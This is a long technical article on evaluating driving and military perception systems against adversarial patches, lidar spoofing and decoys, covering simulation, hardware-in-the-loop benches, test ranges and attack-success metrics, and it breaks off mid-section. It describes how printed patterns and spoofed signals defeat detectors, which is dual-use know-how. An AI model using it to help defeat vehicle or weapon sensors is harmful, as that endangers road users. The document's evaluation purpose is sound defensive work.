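# Testing perception systems under adversarial conditions with synthetic scenes, hardware-in-the-loop benches and test ranges

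## What is tested, and with what equipment

A perception system is the set of sensors and software that a machine uses to detect and classify objects around it. Driverless cars have one, as do many drones and guided weapons. Testing under adversarial conditions measures how much the system's output degrades when someone tries to deceive it, not how it copes with common accidental causes of error such as fog or a dirty lens. Manufacturers, regulators and military test agencies run these tests with computer-generated scenes, on laboratory benches that feed those scenes to real hardware, and on outdoor ranges where the real system encounters real objects and transmitters.

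A test result applies only to the system under test, meaning the exact hardware and software configuration that the evaluators measured. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) points out that changing a sensor's resolution or mounting position can alter its detection performance, and that small software changes can shift behaviour considerably. A car with a raised camera or a retrained network therefore counts as a different system for testing.

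### From sensor to object list

A camera records light. A radar emits radio waves and measures what comes back. A lidar does the same with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, each at a measured distance. Software has to identify the objects in this data, for example by working out that one patch of brightness values in a camera image is a cyclist twelve metres ahead. It usually outputs an object list. Each entry gives a class (car, pedestrian, sign), a position and a size, and often a speed and a confidence score.

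In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) adapted a lidar pipeline for a Volkswagen Passat. The software deletes the ground points and groups the rest with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins densely packed points. The software then draws a three-dimensional box around each group, and a planner steers around the boxes.

Camera systems mostly rely on a neural network that is trained on labelled images and outputs boxes and classes. In *Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems*, Jabłoński, Iwaniec and Jabłoński (2021) used a commercial Mobileye camera that does all its processing internally. For a traffic sign, the camera outputs the type of sign and its position relative to the car. For a lane marking, it outputs four numbers that define a curve: the distance to the line, the heading angle, the curvature,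 and the rate at which the curvature changes. Their lane-keeping software used these numbers and did not receive the image.

Some systems don't produce an object list. The Passat also ran an end-to-end network, which takes a picture of the road and outputs a steering command, so an evaluator has to look for steering errors instead of counting missed detections.

### Adversarial conditions

An adversarial condition is a change that someone deliberately makes to the scene or the signal to cause a perception error. A printed pattern, such as stickers on a stop sign in shapes computed to mislead a neural network, can make the network classify the sign as a speed limit while a human driver still reads "stop". A deceptive signal acts on the sensor directly. For example, someone at the roadside can fire laser pulses at a lidar, timed to arrive when an echo would, so that the lidar registers points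 where the road is empty. A decoy is a physical object made to pass for another, such as an inflatable tank with a heater inside, which can register as a vehicle on a camera and on an infrared sensor.

Much of the relevant equipment comes from research on disturbances that are not adversarial. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied 72 disturbances, including fog, snow, glare and sensor noise, to the Passat's camera and lidar data. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, dropped camera frames and flipped bits in a processor. The benches and vehicles from this research suit adversarial tests quite well, but the failure rates don't apply to them. An adversary can choose the distance, angle and hour at which the system does worst, and an average over ordinary conditions gives little warning of how it will perform then.

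### From all-software to all-physical

Tests on any of this equipment are either closed-loop or open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the car brakes, for example, the following images show the obstacle at a different distance than if it had not braked. Playing back a recording is open-loop testing because the recording stays the same regardless of what the software outputs.

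Engineers also sort tests by how much of the set-up is physical. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes the usual progression from model- to software- to hardware-in-the-loop tests as a way to balance cost, risk and accuracy while problems are still at an early stage.

In model-in-the-loop testing, the driving logic and its surroundings are both computational models. An evaluator can delete a pedestrian from the object list for half a second and see whether the car still stops in time. The test can't show whether a sticker could cause that loss, because it contains no perception system. Some fast simulators have the same limitation even when they run real driving software, because they give it the true positions of everything in the scene ("ground truth") instead of sensor data. In the *SimFusion* (2026) experiments, using ground truth and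 a simplified model of vehicle motion made a test 1.8 to 4 times faster, but could change whether a scenario counted as safe.

Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real software against a synthetic environment, a computer-generated scene with models of how sensors would observe it. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, renders camera images and lidar point clouds. The evaluator can apply an adversarial pattern as a texture on a virtual sign and vary distance, angle and light with little effort. The first experiment set in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) comprises 9,726 scenarios, each with its own environmental or adversarial settings. However, the test includes effects of the real lens, ink or processor only if someone modelled them.

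Hardware-in-the-loop testing feeds simulated inputs to physical sensors or processors. Weapons laboratories test missile seekers this way, and carmakers test cameras and control units. These tests include timing variations and computing faults that pure simulation captures poorly. Yuan and Kurdahi ran driving software on a small embedded computer, connected it to a workstation running the CARLA driving simulator, and dropped camera frames at set rates. The simulated car completed 97% of its overtaking runs when 1% of frames were lost, but only 55% when 10% were lost.

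In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a whole physical vehicle operates in a partly or fully virtual environment. It may drive on a real road or stand on a test bench with its wheels on rollers. *From Code to Road* (2026) distinguishes two ways to feed virtual content to the vehicle. Over-the-air stimulation sends a signal to the sensor from outside, through the sensor's own optics or antenna. Data injection puts the content into the data stream behind the sensor. The difference is important for adversarial testing because a laser attack on a lidar acts on the receiver, which injected data bypasses.

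Testing in a moving vehicle also reveals effects that replay misses. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied their disturbances to recordings and then to live sensor data in the Passat as it drove at 20 km/h on a public street. Impulse noise in the lidar data preserved 96% of the original detections in the recording, but the car failed its run at every intensity. Random thinning of the point cloud removed about a quarter of the detections, yet the car completed the route even at the highest intensity. Flicker is a plausible explanation for the failures. Vehicles dropped out of the object list for a few frames and came back, which could disrupt the planner while barely changing the average number of detections.

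A test range is an instrumented physical site where the real system is exposed to real objects, emitters and lighting, such as sunlight on an adversarial sticker. Betschinske and colleagues write that proving grounds can stage rare events on demand, more safely and reproducibly than ordinary road driving. They also list drawbacks: proving grounds are expensive and slow to set up, the surroundings are much simpler than real traffic, every actor must be controlled precisely, and the weather can't be repeated. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) adds that full-scale testing takes too much space and infrastructure for early or frequent use. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses simulators rather than public traffic, on the grounds that inducing faults among real road users would be excessively risky.

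| Kind of test | Cost | Repeatability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Lowest | High, apart from random variation in the simulator | No physical risk |
| Software-in-the-loop | Low; rendering sensor data takes computing time | As above | No physical risk |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Moderate; needs the bench and the part | High once calibrated, with some variation in hardware timing | Little risk |
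| Vehicle-in-the-loop | High; needs a vehicle, a crew, and a road or rollers | Virtual content repeats; vehicle and weather vary | Virtual obstacles are harmless, but the vehicle can still hit real ones |
| Test range | Usually highest; adds the site, targets and set-up time | Limited by weather, light and control of the actors | Collisions are possible, away from the public |

### Which parts are real

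These labels are used more loosely than the ladder suggests, and an evaluator can't tell from "hardware-in-the-loop" alone whether a test involved a lens. Yuan and Kurdahi use the term for a setup in which the driving computer is the only physical part. Jabłoński and colleagues use it for a real camera pointed at a monitor. On the Passat, it meant replaying recorded sensor data on the car's own computers, with no feedback. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to physical mobile robots combined with a virtual scene. *A Systematic Review of Perception System and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles Research* applies it to a vehicle and real sensors inside the simulation loop.

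It is safer to examine a test set-up part by part. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, divides a test into six components. Each can be real, simulated, absent ("not modelled") or mixed, meaning that real and simulated elements work together in the same run. The paper also uses further grades, such as one for a model reconstructed from real measurements.

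The table applies the scheme to the closed-loop lane-keeping test on the Mobileye bench and to the track tests in a study by Fremont and colleagues, who specified scenarios in simulation and then re-ran matching ones with a real vehicle.

| Component | Camera bench | Track test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: road and environmental conditions | Simulated in CARLA | Real |
| Actors: other road users and their behaviour | Simulated, where present | Real |
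| Perception: sensing and the observations it supplies | Mixed: a real camera films a monitor | Real |
| Localization: estimate of the vehicle's own position and state | Simulated: speed arrives over an imitation vehicle network | Real |
| Actuation: steering, braking and vehicle dynamics | Simulated | Real |
| ECU/control: the electronic control unit and driving software | Mixed: real processor in the camera, imitation control units around it | Real |

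The "mixed" entry in the perception row is the main concern. The camera films the CARLA scene from a screen, so the bench can test how the camera processes a sticker's pattern but not how printed vinyl reflects sunlight.

The term "track test" needs the same care, because a track test may not involve a vehicle. Kettelgerdes and colleagues took measurements on a real test track to study how precipitation affects lidar sensors, and the mapping lists a lidar but no vehicle among their equipment. Such a test can provide excellent evidence about the sensor without showing whether a car would have stopped. "Real" also describes the content rather than physical execution, so a recorded street scene counts as real even if no vehicle is driven during the test. For an adversarial test, the components to check are the one the adversary acts on and every component between it and the claimed effect.

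### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulation or on a bench and how it behaves in the real world. The mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues describes two ways this gap can make test results misleading. False confidence arises when the simulated test is easier than reality and misses the real system's failures. A false alarm is a test failure that does not occur in reality, and it leads engineers to investigate a problem that comes from the simulator.

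If the renderer blurs the fine detail of a printed adversarial pattern, the virtual detector works normally, and the evaluator may clear a system that the real print would defeat. If the renderer shows the pattern in perfect colour and even light, the attack may succeed on screen but fail outdoors, and someone may pay for a defence that isn't needed.

A perception system can give the expected response in a test without recognising the object it is shown. Langer, Bauder and colleagues (2024), in *Testing and Validation of the Vehicle Front Camera Verification Method*, fixed a tablet in front of the windscreen camera of a Tesla Model 3, shielded it with blackened cardboard and played simulated night traffic. The high beam switched off, as it should for an oncoming car. However, plain coloured images could also switch it off, and data from the car's internal network confirmed that the trigger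 was brightness, not a detected road user, so an inspector would learn very little from this test about whether the camera can recognise a vehicle.

Evaluators can check simulated results against runs in a physical vehicle. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* supplements thousands of simulated scenarios with a limited set of such runs, which showed the expected degradation. Data from the same runs was also used to calibrate the synthetic environment, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with runs reserved for checking.

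Formal procedures use three separate steps to decide whether a model can be trusted. Verification checks that the model does what its design specifies. Validation checks how accurately it represents the real world for a stated use. Accreditation is an official decision that it is acceptable for a stated use. A model that passes for daylight camera images must be assessed again before it is accepted for infrared.

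### The order of work

Testers usually run the cheaper tests first and use the results to choose what goes into the expensive ones. In the Passat study, Lambertenghi and colleagues carried out 298 test runs on recordings and another 298 on the car's computers. At that stage they excluded disturbances that took too long to compute for live driving, with limits of 33 milliseconds for camera disturbances and 200 milliseconds for lidar. One snow model took about 35 seconds per point cloud on average. They then carried out 119 runs on the road, starting each disturbance at its highest intensity and lowering it only after a failure. They did not drop disturbances for looking mild on the recordings, which was sensible because results on the recordings were poor predictors of how the car drove.

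The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also favours iterative testing with extensive modelling and simulation, and includes adversarial testing among its methods. So although the stages have a natural order, evaluators go back and forth between them in practice.

An adversarial test campaign starts with a written statement of who the adversary is, which conditions count and how degradation will be measured. The evaluators also need to set the number of runs before they start, because a handful of failed attacks proves little. They then build the synthetic scene and place the adversarial object in it. They present the scene to physical hardware, starting with a camera or infrared sensor and moving on to radar, lidar and several sensors at once. Next, they test the real system against the real object on a range and use the physical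 measurements to check the simulation. They can then work out how missed detections affect the behaviour of the whole system, and decision-makers can use the result when deciding whether to field it.

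## Stating the question: the adversary, the conditions and the measure of degradation

No test can settle whether a perception system is robust in general. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that comprehensive testing no longer works for many machine-learning systems because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and the range of possible inputs is enormous. Configurations also change quickly, so a result may describe a version no longer in use. The guidebook recommends that test teams help write the requirements, so that each one is testable in practice as well as in principle.

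A testable requirement names the system version, the adversary's access and means, the conditions, the error that counts and the tolerated rate. An invented one for a car might read:

> The system is camera C, mounted 1.4 metres above the road and running software 4.2. The adversary has a copy of the detection network and may attach one printed sheet, up to 40 cm wide, to a stop sign. In dry daylight at 50 km/h, the sheet must not prevent detection of the sign before the stopping distance in more than 5% of the approaches in which the car would otherwise have detected it in time.

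Software version 4.3 would need a new test, and so would a system facing an adversary who can also shine a lamp into the camera. Evaluators should define the error just as precisely, because missing a stop sign and reading it as a speed limit are different failures. They should also fix the tolerated error rate before they see any results, or they may be tempted to pick one that the system meets.

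### The adversary's goal and means

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Most perception tests concern evasion attacks, in which someone changes the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or the model itself. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a particular pattern is in view. Testers who put stickers in front of the finished system will probably never find that pattern, so the requirement should state whether it assumes that the training process is trustworthy.

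The taxonomy also calls attacks "physically realizable" if someone can carry them out with real objects, such as stickers on a road sign. It doesn't limit what those objects can be, so the evaluator must. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, set such limits for cameras that look down from aircraft. Their adversary prints one flat decal and sticks it on a single flat upper surface of a vehicle, with no overhang. This rules out a pattern that stretches across the gap between a truck's cab and its cargo bed, which nobody could apply, as well as any change to the pixels after the camera has taken the picture. Pixel attacks show what an adversary could do without the limits of printing, lighting and optics, so their success rates can't be used as estimates for a decal.

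### What the adversary knows

An attacker with full knowledge of the model, which the taxonomy calls white-box access, can calculate which change to a pattern will increase the error most. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption and justify it as a way of testing against the worst case. The resulting error rate will usually be higher than an ordinary vandal could cause, though it can still be lower than an expert could cause if the evaluators' attack was poorly made.

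An attacker with query access can submit inputs and observe the outputs but can't see inside the model. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can keep each small change that lowers the score. The search is harder when the model returns only the final label, though recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The result depends on how many queries the evaluator allows, so the requirement should state that number. An attacker who buys the same camera and sets it up on a bench can make thousands of queries, while one who has to wait for cars to pass a sign can make very few.

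An attacker with no access to the target model has to design the pattern on a substitute and hope that it transfers. A low success rate may then mean only that the substitute was a poor match. The taxonomy uses "black-box" both for this case and for query access, so readers also need to know whether the attacker could query the target.

Keeping a model secret from the attacker doesn't guarantee that it will perform better under attack. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their decals with full access to two models and then tried them on nine others. One decal raised the failure rate of SegFormer-B0, a model they had optimised against, by 10 percentage points more than a harmless decal of the same size did. For DeepLabv3-R101, which they had not optimised against, the difference was 49 points.

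Real attackers may use simple techniques rather than optimised attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. A perception test should therefore include crude attacks, such as paint or a partial cover, alongside optimised ones.

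### Why a fixed library of attacks is not enough

Testers often keep a library of known attacks and run all of them on each new system. Each success proves a weakness, and attacks missing from the library might reveal others. Random variation aside, the rate measured with a library is therefore a lower bound on what the adversary could achieve, as long as every attack in the library respects the limits in the requirement.

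How evaluators combine the attacks also affects the bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each fool a model on 30% of images, with no overlap, either attack alone scores 30%, but an adversary who can choose between them for each image reaches 60%. The higher figure suits an adversary who can tailor the attack to the moment, while someone who leaves one sticker on a sign is limited to the sticker that works best overall.

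The strongest attack on one task can be among the weakest on another. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on OpenPilot, driving software that estimates the distance to the car ahead. Within 20 metres, random noise changed the estimate by 0.3 metres on average, while Auto-PGD, which refines its changes step by step using the model's internals, changed it by 34 metres. On a stop-sign detector, random noise did more damage than Auto-PGD, with accuracy (mean average precision) of 70% under noise and 95% under Auto-PGD. Defences can also be specific to one attack. After the sign detector was retrained on examples of one sticker attack, its accuracy against a different attack fell from 73% to 41%.

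For these reasons testers build adaptive attacks, which they design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The procedure in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) was to read each defence's paper for possible weak points, study the source code, and build an attack around the most promising hypothesis. This got past all thirteen published defences tested. Adaptive attacks can be much stronger than standard ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard suite of attacks fooled a defended image classifier at most 52% of the time, and an adaptive attack more than 85%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun et al., 2025) compared eleven defences and found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass them, although defences with complex or random components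 held up relatively well.

An attack can also fail because the tester made a mistake. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives guidelines to prevent this, but *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that thirteen later defences still had inflated robustness figures. Typical errors included stopping the attack after too few steps. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check in which the tester copies the defended model, changes the copy as little as possible so that it definitely contains a weakness, and runs the same attack on it. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure on the original is little evidence of robustness. A physical test can use the same idea by including a sticker known to fool an unprotected version of the detector.

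### Attack success and net attack success

An attackable case is one in which the system performs correctly when the attack is absent. "Correctly" needs a numerical definition. For detectors, Shrestha and colleagues require a confidence of at least 0.5 and an intersection over union of at least 0.5, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. The attack success rate is then

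$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attackable cases in which the attack causes the specified error}}{\text{all attackable cases}}$$

The rate is undefined, not zero, when there are no attackable cases. Shrestha and colleagues encountered this with a model that takes a text prompt. Given the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", the model found no vehicles even in the clean images, so there was nothing to attack.

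A sticker can cause errors simply by covering part of an object. Evaluators therefore repeat the test with a size-matched control, a harmless object of the same size in the same place, and subtract:

$$\text{net attack success} = \text{ASR}_{\text{adversarial}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A system processes 200 images of stop signs and, with no stickers on the signs, detects 120 and misses 80. With an adversarial sticker on each sign, it still misses those 80 and also misses 30 of the other 120. With a plain grey sticker of the same size, it misses 24 of the 120. The requirement allows a rate of up to 20%.

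| Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All misses with the sticker, over all images | 110/200 = 55% | Fail |
| New misses, over all images | 30/200 = 15% | Pass |
| New misses, over attackable images (attack success rate) | 30/120 = 25% | Fail |
| Attack success rate minus the control's rate (net attack success) | 25% − 20% = 5% | Pass |

The 55% figure overstates the sticker's effect because it includes 80 misses that the sticker didn't cause. The 15% figure can understate the effect, since an evaluator could lower it by adding images in which the system misses the sign even without the sticker.

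The last two figures are both sound but measure different things. The net rate of 5% measures the effect of the printed pattern, which matters to someone choosing a defence against such patterns. Shrestha and colleagues attribute most of the raw success against their detectors to the mere presence of a decal. The 25% measures what an adversary can achieve with a sticker of that size, and a hidden sign endangers the people in the car even if a plain grey square would hide it nearly as well. The rate without any attack should appear next to both, since a system that misses 40% of unaltered signs has a problem that neither figure shows.

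### Measures over a whole approach

A vehicle sees an object many times as it approaches, and a rate over single images ignores the order of the errors. Loss of detection range is

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{adversarial}}$$

where *R* is the greatest distance from which the system detects the object and then keeps detecting it. A drop from 60 to 35 metres may be harmless for a car that can stop in 26. A drop from 30 to 20 metres is smaller but leaves that car too little room.

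The share of the approach during which the system misses the object is

$$M = \frac{\text{distance travelled while the system misses the object}}{\text{length of the approach}}$$

The approach should cover only the stretch where the system detects the object without the attack. If that stretch runs from 50 to 10 metres and the attack causes misses from 50 to 40 and from 22 to 16, then *M* is 16/40, or 40%. Counting video frames instead of metres gives a different result when the car brakes, because a slow car records more frames per metre close to the sign. The longest gap in detection is also worth recording, because one long gap can affect the driving differently from many short ones.

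Some researchers measure the change in a detector's score instead of counting failures. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes tests with printed patches on and around vehicles, filmed from a building and a drone. The researchers recorded how the patches changed the objectness score, the detector's estimate that a region contains an object. This measure can reveal a small effect with few flights. But a vehicle whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.60 is still detected if the threshold is 0.5.

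Averages can hide the weakness that an adversary would look for. Across the attacks and detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested, three defences had almost the same mean precision in detecting people, at about 76%. Their worst results were 41%, 47% and 56%.

### A worked example: the 2026 stop-sign study

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a NIST study, combines range and continuity in one criterion. A simulated car drives towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) while five widely used detectors process the camera images. Each detector gives a confidence score that the sign is there, and the researchers count any score below 0.20 as zero. The average of the five scores must reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres, and must not fall below 0.75 after that.

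The stopping distance in metres is

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyre and road. With a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 on wet (*f* = 0.25). The researchers kept the dry-road distance for every simulated scenario, including those with heavy rain, so the criterion is lenient on wet roads.

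They measured sensitivity separately, as the standard deviation of the five detectors' confidences. A wide spread means the detectors disagree, but a narrow spread is good only if the average confidence is high, because the detectors also agree when all five miss the sign.

The first set had 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4), combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion. A second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and more objects, including trees, graffiti and adversarial patches. With a clear view in good weather, the average passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance, but it did not in the cases below.

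| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | Near 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Cloud, rain, fog and darkness, same ambulance | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered contrast, texture and colour | 0.40 | About 8 m for lasting detection |
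| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance alone delayed detection until 12 metres inside the stopping distance, and the worst weather in these cases added only about 2 metres more, probably because the ambulance already blocked so much of the view. The altered sign shows why the criterion requires continuous detection. In clear weather the average was about 0.65 from 43 to 34 metres, dropped to 0.15, recovered to 0.70 and then fell to 0.42 at 16.55 metres. An evaluator who recorded only the first detection, with a threshold of 0.6, would have recorded a pass.

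The researchers also drove a real car twice with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the average passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and then recovered. At 25 mph, the average stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

These numbers apply to five off-the-shelf detectors and one kind of object, not to the perception system of any particular car. The study also uses "adversarial" more broadly than security testers do. In a security test, an ambulance blocking the view of a sign is an adversarial condition only if someone parked it there to hide the sign. Because the study reports selected cases, its results show how detection can fail but not how often.

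### Weather, and which combinations to run

An adversarial test should include rain, glare and dirt because an adversary can wait for the worst conditions before attacking. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches, the attacks worked better in dim light than in bright light, and better close up than far away.

The attack success rate alone can mislead because bad weather reduces the number of detections that an attack can turn into misses. Suppose a car approaches a sign 100 times in clear weather and misses it 5 times without an adversarial sticker and 24 times with one. In fog, it misses the sign 60 times without the sticker and 66 times with it. The attack success rate falls from 19/95, or 20%, to 6/40, or 15%, so the sticker looks less dangerous in fog even though the car now misses the sign about two times in three. Evaluators should report all four miss rates. If the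 sticker and fog together add more misses than the sum of their separate effects, the combination warrants its own tests.

Running every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. The first set in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* had 972 scenarios. Adding a sixth weather factor with three levels would have raised that to 2,916, and giving each of the original five factors five levels would have raised it to 12,500. A full grid also wastes runs on unlikely weather, such as heavy rain from a cloudless sky. The researchers found from the first set that fog and a low sun were the most harmful factors, and they concentrated on severe conditions in the second. For larger studies, they suggest random sampling or a search that starts from high-sensitivity scenarios.

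Random sampling from realistic conditions estimates how often the system fails, but it may miss a rare combination that an adversary would seek out. A guided search is better at finding such combinations, but because it looks for failures, the share of its runs that fail doesn't measure how common failures are. Another option is a small set of runs in which every pair of settings occurs at least once, such as fog with a sticker, or a sticker with low sun. This needs far fewer runs than a full grid but can miss failures that require three factors at once.

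A sensible plan is to sample at random first, then search around the worst results, and finally repeat the worst combinations with fresh runs. The repeats matter because the worst of several hundred results is usually partly due to bad luck, and only new runs can show how much.

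## Building the synthetic scene and placing the adversarial object in it

Once evaluators have chosen the adversary and the conditions, they need images of the adversarial object as the camera would see it, often thousands. They can paste the adversarial pattern into real photographs, render a whole scene in a simulator, or reconstruct a real site from photographs and place the pattern in the reconstruction. The choice of method can change the attack success rate by tens of percentage points.

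### Pasting a pattern into photographs

A program can paste a pattern into a photograph by shrinking and rotating the digital file and overwriting part of the photograph with it. The rest of the photograph is real, including the camera's noise, and each image takes almost no effort to make. But the pattern keeps the brightness and contrast of the original file, whether the photograph shows noon or dusk.

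Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of digitally pasted and printed patches in *APRICOT*. They computed 60 patches meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as a person or a suitcase, and pasted them into ordinary photographs. Twenty volunteers then took 1,011 photographs of the printed patches in public places. Patches computed for the Faster R-CNN detector produced the intended false object in 50% of the pasted images and 17% of the volunteers' photographs.

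Printing and natural light may not account for the whole drop, because the patches also differed in size. The pasted ones covered 5–25% of the image and the photographed ones typically about 2%. Among patches that covered less than a tenth of the image, the intended object appeared in 7% of pasted images and 15% of photographs, while the rate of false objects of any kind was 80% in pasted images and 41% in photographs. A fair comparison has to use pasted and photographed patches that cover similar shares of the image.

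Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, improved on simple pasting by fitting the pattern to each sign. They took 14,651 road signs in street photographs and worked out a perspective warp for each from four points on its outline. They also adjusted the light:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here *P* is a pixel value in the pattern, α sets the contrast and β the brightness. α and β come from the light and dark parts of the real sign. If white paint on a shaded sign has a value of 0.5 and black paint 0.1, then α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, and white in the pattern also becomes 0.5.

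They compared this with a cruder benchmark that pasted a drawing of a sign onto a background. Against Faster R-CNN, a patch 10 inches (25 cm) square had an attack success rate of 73% on the drawn signs and 39% on the real ones. The cruder benchmark gave the higher rate for every detector and patch size. The researchers also computed the cruder benchmark's patches on drawn signs, so the gap reflects the whole procedure and not just the final image. Lighting mattered more than geometry. Leaving out the lighting correction raised attack success by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on another detector.

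To check realism, Hingun and colleagues took 44 pairs of photographs of signs, with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patch with one rendered onto the clean photograph. They used the same pairs to choose the correction and to report its error, so the error on new signs is probably somewhat larger. The correction is also uniform across the sign, so it can't reproduce a shadow that covers half of it. Because each photograph has a fixed viewpoint, simulating an approach to the sign requires a separate photograph for every distance.

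### Rendering the scene in a simulator

In a simulator, the adversarial pattern is a texture on a 3D model of the sign, so perspective, shadows and obstructions stay consistent from frame to frame. For *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues exported the texture of CARLA's stop sign, painted adversarial patterns on it and put it back. They found it more efficient to attach a sticker to the sign as a separate part.

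Some simulator tests still use a "green screen" method, described in *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), in which the simulator renders a plain coloured rectangle and another program lays the adversarial pattern over it in the finished image. The simulator's light therefore never falls on the pattern. An error of a couple of pixels in locating the rectangle can also make the pattern look quite different in the next frame, which doesn't happen with a printed sheet. According to Phute and colleagues, this inconsistency leads to overestimates of the attack's strength.

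Evaluators use this workaround because an attack algorithm usually needs to know how a small change in each colour of the pattern would alter the detector's output, and Unreal Engine, the game engine CARLA runs on, can't calculate that. Phute and colleagues pair the engine with a second renderer that can. When they retested three published vehicle camouflage patterns in varied weather and with a moving camera, all three became less effective.

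A bigger problem is that a network trained on photographs may do badly on rendered images. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), two off-the-shelf detectors performed so poorly in CARLA that the researchers retrained them on CARLA images before attacking them. Retraining is reasonable for comparing attacks, but someone evaluating a fielded system must test its network unchanged, and should first check how often it detects unaltered objects in the simulator. Romano Martinez and colleagues measured a detection rate of only 75% for their unaltered stop sign.

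*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulations for this kind of attack often ignore or idealise lighting and neglect the material of the painted surface. The geometry also needs checking. Shrestha and colleagues placed nine large markers in their simulated city and compared the markers' expected positions in the image with their actual positions. They found a 40-metre offset between the object and camera coordinates. After they corrected it, the average error was less than one pixel.

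### Reconstructing a real site

Simulated towns don't reproduce real junctions, so to test at a particular place, evaluators can photograph it from many positions and build a 3D model from the pictures. The current method of choice is 3D Gaussian splatting, introduced in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023).

The software calculates the camera position for each photograph and the 3D positions of some points in the scene. It turns each point into a soft, semi-transparent blob with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. The blob is called a "Gaussian" because it fades outwards from its centre along a bell curve. To draw the scene, the software projects the blobs onto the image as flat smudges and blends them. It compares the result with a real photograph taken from the same position, adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, and repeats this until they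 match closely. It can then draw the site from new positions at 30 frames per second or more in full high definition.

The weakness of blobs is that their lighting is fixed. A blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce glints, but it combines the paint with the light that fell on it when it was photographed, so a sign photographed in sunshine stays sunlit. Lou and colleagues describe a version that stores material properties such as base colour and roughness separately, so that the software can recalculate the lighting. They apply it only to the vehicle, because the separation has no unique answer for a whole scene, where a dark area might be dark paint or a shadow. They relight the background with an image-generation model instead. The result looks plausible, but nobody has measured its accuracy.

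| | Pasting into photographs | Simulator | Reconstructed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Needs a separate warp for each photograph; the camera can't move | Exact and consistent between frames | Good near the photographed positions, worse elsewhere |
| Light | Real in the background, approximate on the pattern | Adjustable but simplified | Real, but normally fixed at the time of capture |
| Material | No gloss or surface texture on the pattern | Depends on the properties someone enters | Stored as appearance, not as physical properties |
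| Typical error | Pattern too clear or too bright | Detector behaves differently than on photographs | Poor detail on small or sparsely photographed objects |

### From the printed sheet to the image

Whichever method they use, evaluators have to model what happens to the pattern between the attacker's file and the network's input.

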